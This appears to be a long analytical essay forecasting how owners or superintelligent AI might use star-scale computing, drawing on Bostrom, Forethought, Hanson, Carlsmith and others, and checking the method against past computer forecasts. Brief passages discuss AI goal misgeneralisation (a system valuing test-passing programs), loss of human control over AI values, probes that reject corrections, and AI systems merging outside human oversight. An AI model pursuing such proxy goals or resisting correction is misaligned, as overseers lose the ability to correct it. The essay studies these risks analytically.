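| Human brains only, for all of human history | 10^34 to 10^37 | At most a few thousandths of a second | At most a few billionths of a second |
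| Every animal neuron, in simplified form | 10^45 | 3 days | 0.1 seconds |
| Every animal neuron's electrical behaviour | 10^48 | 8 years | 100 seconds |
| The molecules inside the animals | 10^57 | 8 billion years | 3,200 years |

The simplified version uses 10^4 FLOP to simulate one neuron for one second, which matches the usual estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain. On today's chips, the molecular version would take longer to run than the roughly five billion years the Sun has left. All the evolutionary versions leave out plants, bacteria and weather, although these affected which animals survived.

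These times measure how much of the computer's capacity one replay uses. A single replay would take longer to finish, because each moment depends on the one before. If the computer updates every neuron a thousand times per simulated second, replaying 500 million years takes 1.6 × 10^19 steps in sequence. A chip running two billion steps a second would need about 250 years. Even at 10^15 steps a second, about the fastest that parts made of molecules can switch, the replay would take more than four hours. The owner could still use the whole swarm by running many replays at once.

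It would probably need many replays, because evolution depends heavily on accidents and one replay shows little about what usually happens. If toolmaking species appear in 30% of replays, a hundred replays would estimate that share to within about five percentage points, and 10,000 to within half a point. Running all 10,000 would take 80,000 years of the swarm's time with today's chips, or 12 days near Landauer's limit.

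This forecast depends less on human tastes than most, because an owner with almost any goal might want to know what other minds are like. But it assumes that a superintelligence would find out by simulating those minds in detail. A superintelligence might instead get most of the answer from a coarse model, without simulating the insects.

### Mathematics and science for their own sake

In the future Moravec imagines, programs that started out doing mathematics, physics or engineering have become at least as clever as people, and some earn their living from discoveries. Other writers have imagined minds that seek knowledge whether or not anyone pays for it.

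Mathematics could take up any amount of computing. Suppose a computer searches for proofs by checking every possible string of characters, using 1,000 operations for each. Running near Landauer's limit on the Sun's entire output for five billion years, it could check about 10^60 strings, which covers everything up to 25 characters long. Using all the reachable stars would extend this to about 33 characters. Human and artificial mathematicians have to search far more cleverly, but however well they search, there will always be longer proofs to look for.

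Superintelligent systems or their owners may not want to spend much computing power on seeking knowledge. The people who write about superintelligence are mostly academics and programmers, who would probably include this use because they value it themselves. Most people who could afford to spend their lives on number theory do something else. One copy of a piece of knowledge can also serve everybody. Once someone has proved a theorem, nobody needs to prove it again, whereas a person who enjoys a concert may want another one tomorrow. An owner might therefore lose interest in the remaining questions long before it had answered them all.

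### Art and play

In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what people would do if AI could do everything better than they could. According to *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024), he calls such a society "post-instrumental" because even efforts at self-improvement would be more effective if people left them to AI.

*Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes his suggestions. People could spend their time appreciating art with much better taste than they have now, or contemplating scientific truths that machines have already discovered. They could drink tea, which may be as good the 162,330th time as the first. Those who wanted to risk failure could play sports or climb Everest without help. Those who wanted to be needed could keep religious rituals or honour a grandmother's wishes, since a robot can't do these things for them.

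The reviewer doubts that all of these would survive. Weightlifting would be dull if a computer could predict from someone's genes and training exactly how much they would lift. Prayer might feel like a routine obligation if a superintelligence had established which religion was true. The reviewer prefers a possibility that Bostrom mentions only in passing, places where the machines can't rescue anyone, and extends it to suggest that someone tired of paradise could forget it and live a whole life as Napoleon.

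These are reasonable forecasts of what people would want, because they are based on what people already do. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* objects that Bostrom never considers how anything other than a human would live in such a world, and argues that it is a fantasy that humans would rule it while keeping their present biology and desires. The objection is fair if one reads the book as a prediction about superintelligent systems, because most of Bostrom's suggestions are remedies for boredom or for feeling useless, and AI systems need not ever feel bored.

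Leisure would also use little computing. If ten billion people each had a private world with a million simulated inhabitants, they would need 10^31 FLOP/s, or one part in 400 million of what the Sun could power with today's chips, so a civilisation could devote itself entirely to play without needing a Dyson swarm.

### As much pleasure as possible

Hedonistic utilitarians, who believe that the best outcome is the one with the most pleasure minus pain, would find a use for the whole swarm. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, points out that animals produce very little of either for the energy they use, compared with what advanced computers might achieve. He uses "hedonium" for computing hardware arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for the equivalent for pain. If a civilisation used even a modest part of a galaxy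 for either, the pleasure and pain of all the people and animals on Earth would hardly affect the total.

Shulman assumes by default that pleasure and pain can be produced equally efficiently. Pain seems easier to cause, but he attributes this to evolution. A fatal injury reduces an animal's expected number of offspring by more than a single mating increases it, so animals evolved to feel the pain of such an injury more strongly than the pleasure of mating. A designer who wanted to maximise either feeling wouldn't face that constraint.

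In the comments, a reader called Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so good states might be inherently harder to produce. Shulman answered that evolution tied pain to damage because the link was useful, and that artificial minds needn't have it. Knutsson, replying to Shulman's post, objected that even if hardware for pleasure and hardware for pain ran equally efficiently, the hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to create.

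The result depends heavily on the assumption that hedonium and dolorium are equally efficient. Suppose owners devote 1% of a galaxy's computing to hedonium and 0.1% to dolorium. Under that assumption, this produces ten times as much pleasure as pain, but if dolorium is ten times as efficient, the amounts are equal. Shulman's symmetry is a sensible starting point when nothing else is known, but nobody has measured either efficiency or knows how many operations a unit of pleasure would take.

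Hedonium could account for more computing than much more popular uses, even though it looks like a clear case of projection because it comes from one moral theory that few people hold. A thousand people who wanted only comfortable lives would leave nearly all of a star's output unused, while one hedonistic utilitarian with access to the rest would use all of it. The most common wish is therefore a poor guide to where most of the computing would go. How far such an owner could carry out its plans depends on the other owners, who may compete or trade with it.

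### A goal no human would recognise

An owner might want something that no one has listed as a possible use. Training can leave an AI system pursuing something that was once only a means to an end, like the simple agent that kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. A system that had learned to value programs that pass tests might use a star's worth of computing power to write and test trivial programs until the star burned out. People would understand each step but see no purpose in the activity as a whole.

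Moravec thought that the affairs of future minds would be as far beyond human concerns as ours are beyond those of bacteria. This forecast doesn't project human concerns onto those minds, but only because it has almost no content. We can't estimate how much computing power a purpose would take if we can't describe the purpose, and we can't say what evidence would count against the forecast.

Forecasters should still give such goals some probability, even though any number would be a guess. A forecaster who divides all the probability among people, proofs, games and pleasure assumes without argument that the owner will want something humans have already thought of. The share set aside for everything else should depend mainly on how likely the forecaster thinks it is that people will lose control of what AI systems want.

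### Whether software can feel anything

Most of these uses matter morally only if the minds involved are conscious. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom assumes they would be if a computer copied a brain's processes closely enough, perhaps down to individual synapses (the connections between neurons). His assumption is a version of computational functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how a system processes information rather than what it is made of.

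Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, rejects it. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026), which PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes does not represent his employer's views, he argues roughly as follows:

1. The physical quantities in a chip, such as voltages, vary continuously.
2. They count as symbols, such as 0 and 1, only when someone sorts them into categories and gives the categories a meaning.
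3. Whoever does this must already have experiences.
4. So computation depends on a mind that has experiences, and can't create one.

Lerchner concludes that software can simulate consciousness but never have it. He allows that a non-living artificial system might be conscious, but because of its physical make-up, not its program. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on more biological grounds, arguing that consciousness depends on physical processes organised like a metabolism. It also finds earlier versions of Lerchner's argument in the work of John Searle and others.

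Functionalists dispute the second step. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that a film of a brain isn't conscious, and that a table of answers isn't either, even if an observer has labelled the answers as thoughts. But a working machine has a causal structure that doesn't depend on labels. If an engineer raises the voltage on one wire, the same other wires respond, whatever anyone calls them. If a machine had all the internal structure that matters for consciousness in a brain, being made of silicon would not be a reason to deny that it was conscious.

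*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) uses a comparison to explain what the two sides disagree about. A simulated curry isn't food, but digital money is real money, because money doesn't have to be made of paper or metal. Consciousness could be like either. If it depends on brain chemistry, a simulated brain feels nothing, and if it depends only on information processing, a simulated brain feels what a real one would. No experiment has settled the question, and designing one is hard because a perfect simulation would claim to be conscious whether or not it was.

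The answer could also change the computing estimates in the evolution table. If feelings depend on what happens inside neurons, a simplified replay of evolution might not produce any, and a replay detailed enough to produce them might need a trillion times as much computing power.

Owners' beliefs about whether computers can feel will affect what they do, whether or not those beliefs are right. An owner who agreed with Lerchner would not build hedonium out of ordinary computers, though it might try to build some other kind of machine that could feel. It would also see no moral reason to avoid replaying evolution, and if it were wrong, it could cause immense suffering without knowing it.

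### Suffering as a by-product

This could happen without anyone being cruel. About 10^22 animals, mostly tiny invertebrates, are alive at any time, so one replay of evolution would contain roughly 5 × 10^30 years of animal life. Most of the animals would die young from starvation, disease or predation, since natural selection works largely through early deaths. The 10,000 replays needed for good statistics would contain as much animal life as Earth would support in five trillion years.

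Even if the chance that the simulated animals could suffer were 1%, the expected suffering would equal 50 billion years of suffering on Earth. This figure should be used with care, because it is proportional to the probability, which nobody has a good way to estimate. But the probability would have to be extremely small for the expected suffering not to matter.

An owner who cared could avoid much of it by simulating in detail only the animals being studied and representing the rest with statistics, as Bostrom suggests for the unobserved parts of an ancestor simulation. That wouldn't work if the owner wanted to know how nervous systems evolve, because the animals' brains would then be the object of study.

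Play raises the same problem. Simulating a convincing life as Napoleon requires hundreds of thousands of soldiers, many of whom die painfully or freeze on the retreat from Moscow. Bostrom mentions the possibility of "shadow-people", who feel nothing and are simulated only well enough to fool the main character. He doubts that simulating them would necessarily take much less computing power, or even that something could behave exactly like a person without being conscious.

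Some owners might deliberately make the minds they run suffer. A machine with a millionth of the computing power that AI uses today could run about a hundred minds at human speed, so a ban on such cruelty would have to cover private computers all over the world. Enforcing it might require surveillance that many people would find intolerable.

Not every simulated life would be harmful. Bostrom points out that most people think the existence of the human race is good, despite everything people have suffered, so it isn't obvious that creating another one would be wrong. Few people would be as confident that another 500 million years of insect life would be good.

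### How far today's training could reach

AI companies already try to give their systems values, through written principles and training that rewards the behaviour people prefer. If those systems help to design their successors, some of these values could eventually influence how a star's worth of computing power is used. Forethought lists value lock-in as one of the main challenges of an intelligence explosion, and argues that people can't leave all of these challenges to later AI systems.

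Values would have to survive many generations of AI systems to have this influence. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing on a particular value intact, the chance that it survives 100 generations is 37%. Raising the chance per generation to 99.99% raises the chance of survival to 99%. Software can be copied exactly, and an agent usually has some reason to keep its goals, so 99.99% is conceivable for systems that try to preserve a value and know how. Today's developers can't reliably check what a system values, so the risk of losing a value is probably highest in the first few generations.

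A value could also survive and still not determine the outcome. Suppose a superintelligent system wants to help people and avoid harm, as its developers intended. If helping people means helping those who already exist, the system could give everyone alive a digital life using one part in 500 trillion of the swarm's capacity, and might never build the swarm. If it also means creating happy people, the system would fill the swarm with them. Its developers may never have considered the difference, because it hardly matters for a system that answers questions and writes software.

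Another drawback of training on human behaviour is that people often know about suffering and do little to prevent it, as most do with factory farming. A system that learned its values from what people do might therefore not care about animals and digital minds, though one that learned from what people write might.

Distance would make values harder to update. A probe travelling at a fifth of the speed of light would take more than 20 years to reach the nearest star system. If its makers changed their minds during the trip, they could send a correction that would overtake the probe, but this would work only if the probe had been designed to accept corrections. Otherwise it would arrive with the goals it had at launch, and a probe bound for a distant galaxy could still be acting on those goals billions of years after its makers had given them up.

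## Allowing for many owners who compete, trade or coordinate

How people would use a star's worth of computing power depends on how many of them own it, as well as on what they want. Someone might want to run copies of themselves, which nobody else wants, and also to create happy civilisations, which nearly everyone wants. A single owner might run the copies, while ten billion owners with exactly the same tastes might create the civilisations, provided they could make one another contribute.

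### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) shows this with an example in which people can buy three goods:

- **Basics** are food, shelter and comforts for oneself. Each extra dollar spent on them matters less than the one before.
- **Self-sims** are simulations of oneself, or anything else that nobody else cares about.
- **Consensium** is whatever everyone values, perhaps new civilisations full of joy and adventure.

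Each person's satisfaction is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^(−12))g

where x is what that person spends on their own basics, y is what they spend on their own self-sims, and g is what everybody together spends on consensium. It is a moral public good, something many people want to exist for moral reasons and that benefits all of them whoever pays. A dollar of self-sims is worth 5 billion times as much to its buyer as a dollar of consensium.

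Suppose one person controls all of the world's $100 trillion in spending money. Once this person has spent x dollars on basics, the next dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x) to their satisfaction, which falls to 0.025 when x reaches 400. After that, a dollar adds more satisfaction when spent on self-sims, so the rest of the money goes on them.

If ten billion people each have $10,000 and decide separately how to spend it, they all reason the same way, and each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on simulations of themselves.

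Suppose they can bind themselves to act together, so that whenever one person puts a dollar into consensium, everyone does. Giving up one dollar then buys $10 billion of consensium, which adds 10^10 × 5 × 10^(−12) = 0.05. This is twice what a dollar of self-sims adds, so nobody buys self-sims. People also stop buying basics sooner, at $100, where the next dollar adds 0.05. Each person puts the remaining $9,900 into consensium.

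| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If N people agree to spend a dollar each on consensium, the total is worth N × 5 × 10^(−12) to each of them. This equals the 0.025 each would get from spending the dollar on self-sims when N is 5 billion. In general, a shared good is worth buying together only if the number of people exceeds the ratio of the value of a private dollar to the value of a shared one. If four billion people owned everything, they would buy no consensium however well they coordinated, but six billion would spend more than $98 trillion on it.

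Nobody knows the real ratio. Forethought considers a ratio of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible, so the switch could require anywhere from a small town's population to most of humanity.

### Why people might not pay

Everybody in the example gains from acting together, but each would gain even more by letting the others pay:

| What one person does | What the others do | That person's satisfaction |
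|---|---|---|
| Pays | Pay | 505 |
| Keeps the money | Pay | 755 |
| Keeps the money | Keep theirs | 260 |
| Pays | Keep theirs | 10 |

Keeping the money is better whatever the others do. If everyone keeps it, they each end up with 260 when they could have had 505. Economists call this free-riding, and governments deal with it by taxing people. But taxes also force people to pay for things they don't value, so Forethought looked for a voluntary method.

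Owners could coordinate through a contract that takes effect only if enough people sign. If everyone must sign, one stubborn or confused person can block it. If only 90% must sign, people are tempted to leave the signing to others. Forethought models a thousand people who value consensium 1% as much as self-sims and decide independently whether to sign such a contract to pay $1 each. When each person has about an 89.5% chance of signing, nobody can gain by changing their own odds, and the contract takes effect only about a third of the time.

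Larger groups can do much worse. With 100 million people who value consensium at 0.001% of self-sims, a successful contract would give each person $900 worth of benefit for $1, but would almost never succeed. (Forethought puts the chance at 0.001%. Its equation gives about 0.1%, which is still hopeless.)

Superintelligent advisers could make contracts cheaper to write and enforce, but they could also help people cheat. Someone who expected a deal could edit their own mind to stop valuing consensium, so that the organisers would leave them out of the deal and the others would pay for it. If everyone did this, nobody would pay. Forethought therefore prefers to spread power widely under governments that can tax.

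Owners can also trade over ideals they don't share, which philosophers call moral trade. Suppose the owner of one galaxy wants pleasure and the owner of another wants freedom. Each could accept a little less of their ideal in their own galaxy in exchange for a lot more of it in the other. But even if both galaxies became nearly perfect by both standards, each owner would only double the amount of what they value. A hundredfold gain would require a way of life that was nearly ideal by a hundred standards.

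### Preferences that reverse the result

The example assumes that people value self-sims and consensium linearly, so the trillionth dollar spent on them counts as much as the first. Without this assumption, the results can change completely, as Forethought's own alternatives show.

People might always devote a fixed share of their money to shared causes. Many seem to do so now, since they rarely give more to charity when they learn how much good it does. If everyone gave 2%, consensium would get $2 trillion whether one person or ten billion owned the world, and coordination would not change that amount.

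If both kinds of good have diminishing returns, coordination helps, but dividing the wealth without coordination does harm. Suppose satisfaction is √x + 0.1√g, where x is now all private spending. One owner would give 1% to the shared good. Ten thousand separate owners would give 0.0001% in total, because it takes much more money to satisfy ten thousand people's private wants than one person's. If the ten thousand acted together, they would give 99%.

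Shared spending can even be highest under a single ruler. Suppose each person wants only $9,000 of private goods, and cares so little about consensium that they would buy those first even if everyone coordinated. A ruler with $100 trillion would spend $9,000 on private goods and have nearly all of it left for consensium. Ten billion people sharing the same sum would spend $90 trillion on private goods and have only $10 trillion left.

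Forethought thinks linear preferences will probably matter most after an intelligence explosion, because very rich people would soon have enough of anything with diminishing returns. People with linear preferences would also be more willing to swap a secure claim near Earth for a larger, riskier one far away, so they might end up owning most of space.

Bostrom (2024) observes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. Someone with linear preferences wouldn't care which they got. This is good evidence about most people, but it doesn't refute Forethought's argument, because the few who would take the gamble could own most of the galaxies. A forecaster needs to know the owners' preferences, weighted by how much each owns.

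Coordination also depends on people agreeing only in part, since they would buy the same thing without a deal if they all wanted it, and would have nothing to buy together if they had nothing in common. They might also agree on something narrower than consensium. A nationalist who valued the nation's benefit 100 times as much as consensium would do better to pool money with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide. People might instead agree to leave large regions of space as nature reserves, in which case better coordination would mean fewer computers.

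### A race for unclaimed stars

These examples assume that owners can keep what they have. Far from Earth, a star might simply belong to whoever reached it first. The economist Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argues that this could determine how colonists behave whatever their ancestors wanted:

1. Nobody can enforce property rights in empty star systems against probes that arrive at a large fraction of the speed of light.
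2. Colonists want different things, and each colony can act on its own wishes.
3. The colonies that do most to send probes out quickly win the next systems, and their descendants inherit their habits.
4. After enough generations, everyone at the frontier does whatever keeps them there.

At a stable frontier, each colony launches a huge number of probes, and on average only one survives to found another colony. If more survived, some colonists could pull ahead by accepting slower growth in numbers in return for more speed. Suppose one probe in a trillion survives the trip, and the danger is constant along the way. Probes that were twice as hard to destroy would survive one time in a million, so colonists would be willing to use up to a million times as many resources on each.

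Colonists like these would use their computers to design and steer probes and to find unclaimed stars. Those who fell behind would hurry to catch up. They would use up whatever supported fast growth and leave the rest. Hanson suggests that collecting most of a star's light might take too long to be worth it, which would explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight. A race for space could therefore produce fewer star-sized computers than a settled society would.

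The argument depends on many generations of selection. *Space races* points out that probes which cross very long distances in one trip would go through only a few generations, so competition might lead to different behaviour. The expansion of the universe also limits how far the race can go.

Patient owners could join in, too, by sending probes as fast as anyone else's, with instructions to start creating happy people only once no free galaxies remained in reach. The instructions would take up very little memory. If carrying them slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind over ten billion light-years.

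In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith examines the idea that owners with good values can copy any rival's methods until it is time to use the resources. He thinks this may fail against agents he calls "locusts", which want to expand and consume resources for its own sake. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to make its next trip 1% faster. An owner who wanted to fill that galaxy with people or paperclips couldn't copy the locust without destroying the galaxy it wanted to use.

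Binding agreements could stop a race between owners who all want to use the stars, since they all lose by burning fuel and building weapons. But a locust has nothing to gain by slowing down, so agreements can't stop it. Someone would have to prevent locusts from arising or keep them weak, perhaps by limiting who could launch probes or build armies. A single dominant power could do this, but it could also become a tyranny or stop all further learning. It would have to set the limits before the probes left, since its orders might take millions of years to reach them. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would probably need such limits, at least against locusts.

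How much the locusts would win depends on whether an owner can defend a galaxy using few resources. A reader of the talk put the chance that space favours defenders at about 80%, and guessed that unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20%. Carlsmith is rightly wary of such confidence, because nobody has fought an interstellar war or knows what weapons a superintelligence could invent.

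Even a universe full of locusts would contain a great deal of thinking, because they would need to be superintelligent to outdo each other. They might also be conscious. But most of their computing would go into expansion and war, and further research or defence might never stop being worthwhile.

Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. His 1998 model is most useful as a forecast of what happens if they don't coordinate.

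### Merging instead of fighting

Unlike people, rival AI systems might be able to build a new system that pursues both their goals, check its design together and hand everything over to it. Suppose one has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy half of their combined resources. On average, fighting would leave the stronger with 30% of the present total and the weaker with 20%. Both would do better with a merged system that devoted 60% of the resources to the stronger's goals and 40% to the weaker's, and it would no longer need to spend computing power on outguessing a rival.

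Maximising a weighted sum of two owners' goals can leave one owner with nothing. If both owners have linear preferences and their goods cost the same, a system told to maximise 0.6 times the first owner's goal plus 0.4 times the second's would spend everything on the first, because each dollar adds more to the total there. The second owner would instead need a guaranteed 40% of the resources, or a lottery held in advance that gave it a 40% chance of everything. With diminishing returns, the system would usually spend something on both goals, even with a weighted sum.

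Each side also has to be sure that the other is handing over all its weapons and stating its real goal. An AI system's goal may be so mixed up with the rest of its program that nobody can isolate it. Bargaining could also reward threats. A system that could destroy half of what its rival valued might demand a larger share, so both might build weapons before negotiating. They could avoid this arms race by agreeing beforehand to the shares they expected it to produce, but they might disagree about who would win.

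If such mergers work, a world of many owners could end up with one, without any conquest. The world's computers might then serve a mixture of goals that none of the original owners had.

### Cooperating with beings nobody can contact

The number of owners might matter much less if people cooperated with beings too far away to exchange messages with. Oesterheld proposes such cooperation in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, adapting a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who reason in similar ways each choose, without communicating, whether to give every other player $2 or take $5 for themselves. Each player gets $38 if everyone gives but only $5 if everyone takes. Yet whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by taking than by giving.

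Causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it brings about, therefore recommends taking. Evidential decision theory judges an action by the outcomes a person should expect on learning that they had chosen it. A player's decision to give is evidence about how similar people decide. If that evidence raises each of the other 19 players' probability of giving by 14 percentage points, the player should expect to gain 19 × $2 × 0.14, or $5.32, which is more than the $5 given up. With a billion other players, an increase of a few billionths in that probability would be enough.

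The universe may be large enough to contain vast numbers of similar reasoners. Suppose an owner cares only about preventing suffering, and hardly any is left where it lives. It could reduce suffering slightly further, or use the same resources to create art and science that distant beings would value 100 times as much. If it chooses the art and science, it has evidence that similar owners elsewhere, who care about art but could prevent suffering with few resources, will do so. Oesterheld concludes that all of them should pursue the same weighted sum of everyone's goals. Writers now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds.

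Forethought points out that it would remove the temptation to free-ride, because an owner who kept the money would have to expect the others to keep theirs. It could also make a dictator buy consensium. What matters is this ratio:

(similar reasoners who share the owner's common values) / (similar reasoners who share its private values)

In the $100 trillion example, the dictator would switch to consensium if the ratio exceeded 5 billion. Forethought suggests that the ratio could be more than 10^30. The formula implies that the dictator would then spend far less than a cent on food, so it clearly isn't reliable at such extremes.

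DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents may be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. The ratio could then be close to one, and an owner would have little reason to change its plans. DiGiovanni thinks this probably applies to advanced superintelligences as well as to people.

Owners would also have to guess what distant beings want and can do. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem in which nobody has full information and it is hard to choose which compromise to aim for. Anyone who accepts causal decision theory can reject the whole idea of cooperating this way, because an owner's choice has no effect on the distant beings.

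A forecaster therefore has to predict which decision theory the owners will accept and how similar their reasoning is to that of beings nobody has observed. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) did some of this work, though according to CLR's *Overview*, the center doesn't currently treat it as a priority. That is little evidence about whether the idea is right, but the field is small and its main questions are open.

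### The cosmic host

Bostrom considers whether a "cosmic host" already sets the rules. By this he means the beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, such as civilisations that span galaxies, the people running a simulation we live in, or a god. He thinks a host probably exists, because it could exist in several independent ways. Its members might come to share norms because advanced societies converge on the same values, or because each predicts the others' choices and adjusts its own.

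A superintelligence might follow these norms out of prudence, since the host could affect things it cares about elsewhere. It might also have moral reasons, just as a strong passenger in a sleeping compartment may have reason to leave the window open if everyone else has asked for it. Under the norms, a newcomer might be allowed to use some of its computing power as it liked and be expected to use the rest for others. In an extreme case, a superintelligence that wanted only what the host wanted would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred this.

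Bostrom mentions most of the difficulties himself. The host's members might ignore or fight one another, in which case there might be no common norms. If there are norms, we have little idea what they require. They might give equal weight to every civilisation, or weight each one by its energy or its computing power, and these rules would favour very different uses. So even if Bostrom is right that a host exists, a forecaster can't use his argument to predict whether a star-sized computer would run simulations, prove theorems or stay switched off.

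### The assumptions a forecast has to state

A forecast of how people or AI systems will use vast computing power should state how many owners there will be, how they can enforce agreements with each other, and how quickly further purchases lose value to them. Changing any one of these assumptions can reverse the result. In the $100 trillion example, spending on consensium falls from $99 trillion to zero if the owners can't enforce an agreement, even though their values stay the same.

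An average can hide large differences between scenarios. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to ten billion owners under a government that can tax them, 30% to ten billion owners without such a government, and 30% to a single owner. With Forethought's linear preferences, the share for consensium is 99% in the first case and nothing in the other two, so the expected share is about 40%, which occurs in none of them. Reporting each case with its probability is more useful.

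Some evidence about these assumptions could arrive long before anyone builds a star-sized computer. We could see whether governments agree on who owns what in space before self-copying probes exist, and whether AI systems learn to prove to each other that they will keep a promise. Economists can also check whether people give a larger share of their money to shared causes as they grow richer, and whether they give more when others agree to match their donations.

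## Testing the method against past forecasts and present AI systems

We can't check a forecast about a star-sized computer, but we can check the forecasts people have made since the 1940s about how computers would be used. Computing power has grown enough since then to make this a fair test. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, did about 5,000 additions a second. Today's AI systems together do at least 10^23 operations a second, an increase of 19 orders of magnitude. Running today's chips on the Sun's whole output would increase computing power by fewer than 17 more orders of magnitude.

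### Three computers for Britain

The mathematician Douglas Hartree built Britain's first differential analysers, mechanical machines for solving equations. *Three digital computers* (Landau, 2008) quotes a 1969 lecture in which Lord Bowden described a conversation he had with Hartree after joining the computer maker Ferranti in 1950. Hartree thought that three computers then under construction, in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do every calculation the country would ever need. In another version, in the LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree*, he allowed for a fourth in Scotland.

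Bowden was recalling a conversation from nearly 20 years before, so the wording may not be exact. But he added that Hartree told the story at his own expense for the rest of his life, which makes the gist believable. The more famous remark that the world needed only five computers, usually attributed to IBM's Thomas Watson, has no good source. It may be a garbled version of his son's statement to IBM's stockholders in 1953 that the company had expected five orders for one model from a sales trip and got 18.

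Hartree's estimate was reasonable if the amount of calculation stayed the same. A speaker in an interview for the American broadcaster WGBH says that ENIAC could have solved in a week all the problems that US computing offices handled in about six months. At that rate, one machine could do about 26 times the country's work, and three would have seemed more than enough for Britain.

The same speaker gives other reasons for the low estimates. The scientists who built computers were used to equipment that few people needed, such as wind tunnels and observatories. Programming took advanced mathematics, and a fast machine would finish a problem and then stand idle, still costing money, until somebody prepared the next one.

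These estimates left out the work that people would find for computers once calculation became cheap. Hartree had even seen some of this work. In 1947 he invited the catering firm J. Lyons to Cambridge to discuss whether a computer could help with its accounts, and Lyons later built LEO, the first computer used for business.

Howard Aiken, who designed early computers at Harvard, expected business and science to need different machines. Cook (2021), in *Differential Equations and Department Stores*, quotes him saying in 1955 that if the same basic design could both solve differential equations and prepare a department store's bills, it would be "the most amazing coincidence I have ever encountered". Cook explains that Aiken was talking about what was practical, not what was possible in theory. Aiken was still wrong, since an ordinary laptop now does both.

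### Twelve uses forecast in 1949

Some forecasters did much better. Edmund Berkeley, an actuary who worked with early computers, described a dozen future devices in his 1949 book *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. He later scored them in *Computers* (Berkeley, 1980). He marked eight as done, including an automatic library, an automatic translator and automatic controls for other machinery. The automatic typist, which would read a page and copy it, was largely done. The automatic stenographer, which would take dictation, was only beginning, and a general machine for recognising sights and sounds existed only in parts. The "weather brain" was not yet done.

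Berkeley's marks were generous in places. In 1949 he had imagined a translator that would turn a phrase into any language and pronounce it, but nobody could buy one in 1980. But he was harsh about the weather brain, since computers had been helping to forecast the weather for about 25 years, though they couldn't control it as he had hoped. Today computers do nearly everything on the list except control the weather. He had also imagined people talking to "a small pocket instrument that we carry around with us", which would store and supply information.

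He correctly predicted what computers would do, but not how engineers would build them. In 1949 he expected personal machines to use a few electronic tubes and spools of magnetic wire or tape, and he admitted in 1980 that he had not foreseen silicon chips.

None of his twelve devices was for entertainment. Nearly all would do something people already did, such as typing, translating or keeping addresses, and he did not say which would use the most computing.

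Berkeley ended the 1980 article with three more forecasts. One was that more than half of human programming would vanish as computers took over. This has begun to come true more than 40 years later, since AI now writes most of the production code at Google. But the forecast had no date, so no delay could have proved it wrong.

### How well futurists have done

Epoch AI, whose procedure for forecasting particular technologies depends on this kind of work, thinks the track record of futurists "really doesn't look so bad". It gives no counts, and how good the record looks depends heavily on the subject of the forecasts and on who scores them.

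One of the better reviews of past forecasts is Richard Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), which checks 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. About 80% of their forecasts about computers and communications were right, but fewer than half were right in other fields. Their list included home computers and pocket telephones, but also human hibernation. Albright attributes the success in computing mainly to long, steady trends in cost and capability, which forecasters could extrapolate.

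The inventor Ray Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and scored 86% of them as correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to judge the same predictions, and they rated fewer than half as true. The disagreement is partly about whether a technology must be in common use, or only exist, for a prediction to count as correct. For example, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Dictation software was on sale by then, but nearly everyone still typed.

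Companies' forecasts of how popular their own products will be are especially unreliable. In the 1960s, computer makers expected timesharing, in which many people use one large machine at once through terminals, to become very popular. History of Computer Communications reports that General Electric, which sold such machines, projected that 75% of computers would support timesharing by 1970. IBM, which had been slower to offer it, expected it to make up 30% of the market. *Business Week* expected sales to reach $2.5 billion within five years, up from $20 million in 1968. Cheap small computers took over much of this work, and shared machines became popular again decades later as cloud computing.

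### What computers came to do

People now use a great deal of computing for things that hardly feature in these early forecasts. Video made up about two-thirds of internet traffic in 2022, according to the network company Sandvine. Mills and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Greener Gaming*, estimated that video games used about 34 terawatt-hours of electricity a year in the United States, including the screens and networks. In 2025 the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put Bitcoin mining at 138 terawatt-hours a year worldwide. Nobody records the world's computing by purpose, but electricity allows a rough comparison:

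| Use | Average power |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, worldwide | 16 gigawatts |
| AI, worldwide, early 2025 | 3.5 to 10.5 gigawatts |
| Video games, United States only, 2016 | 4 gigawatts |

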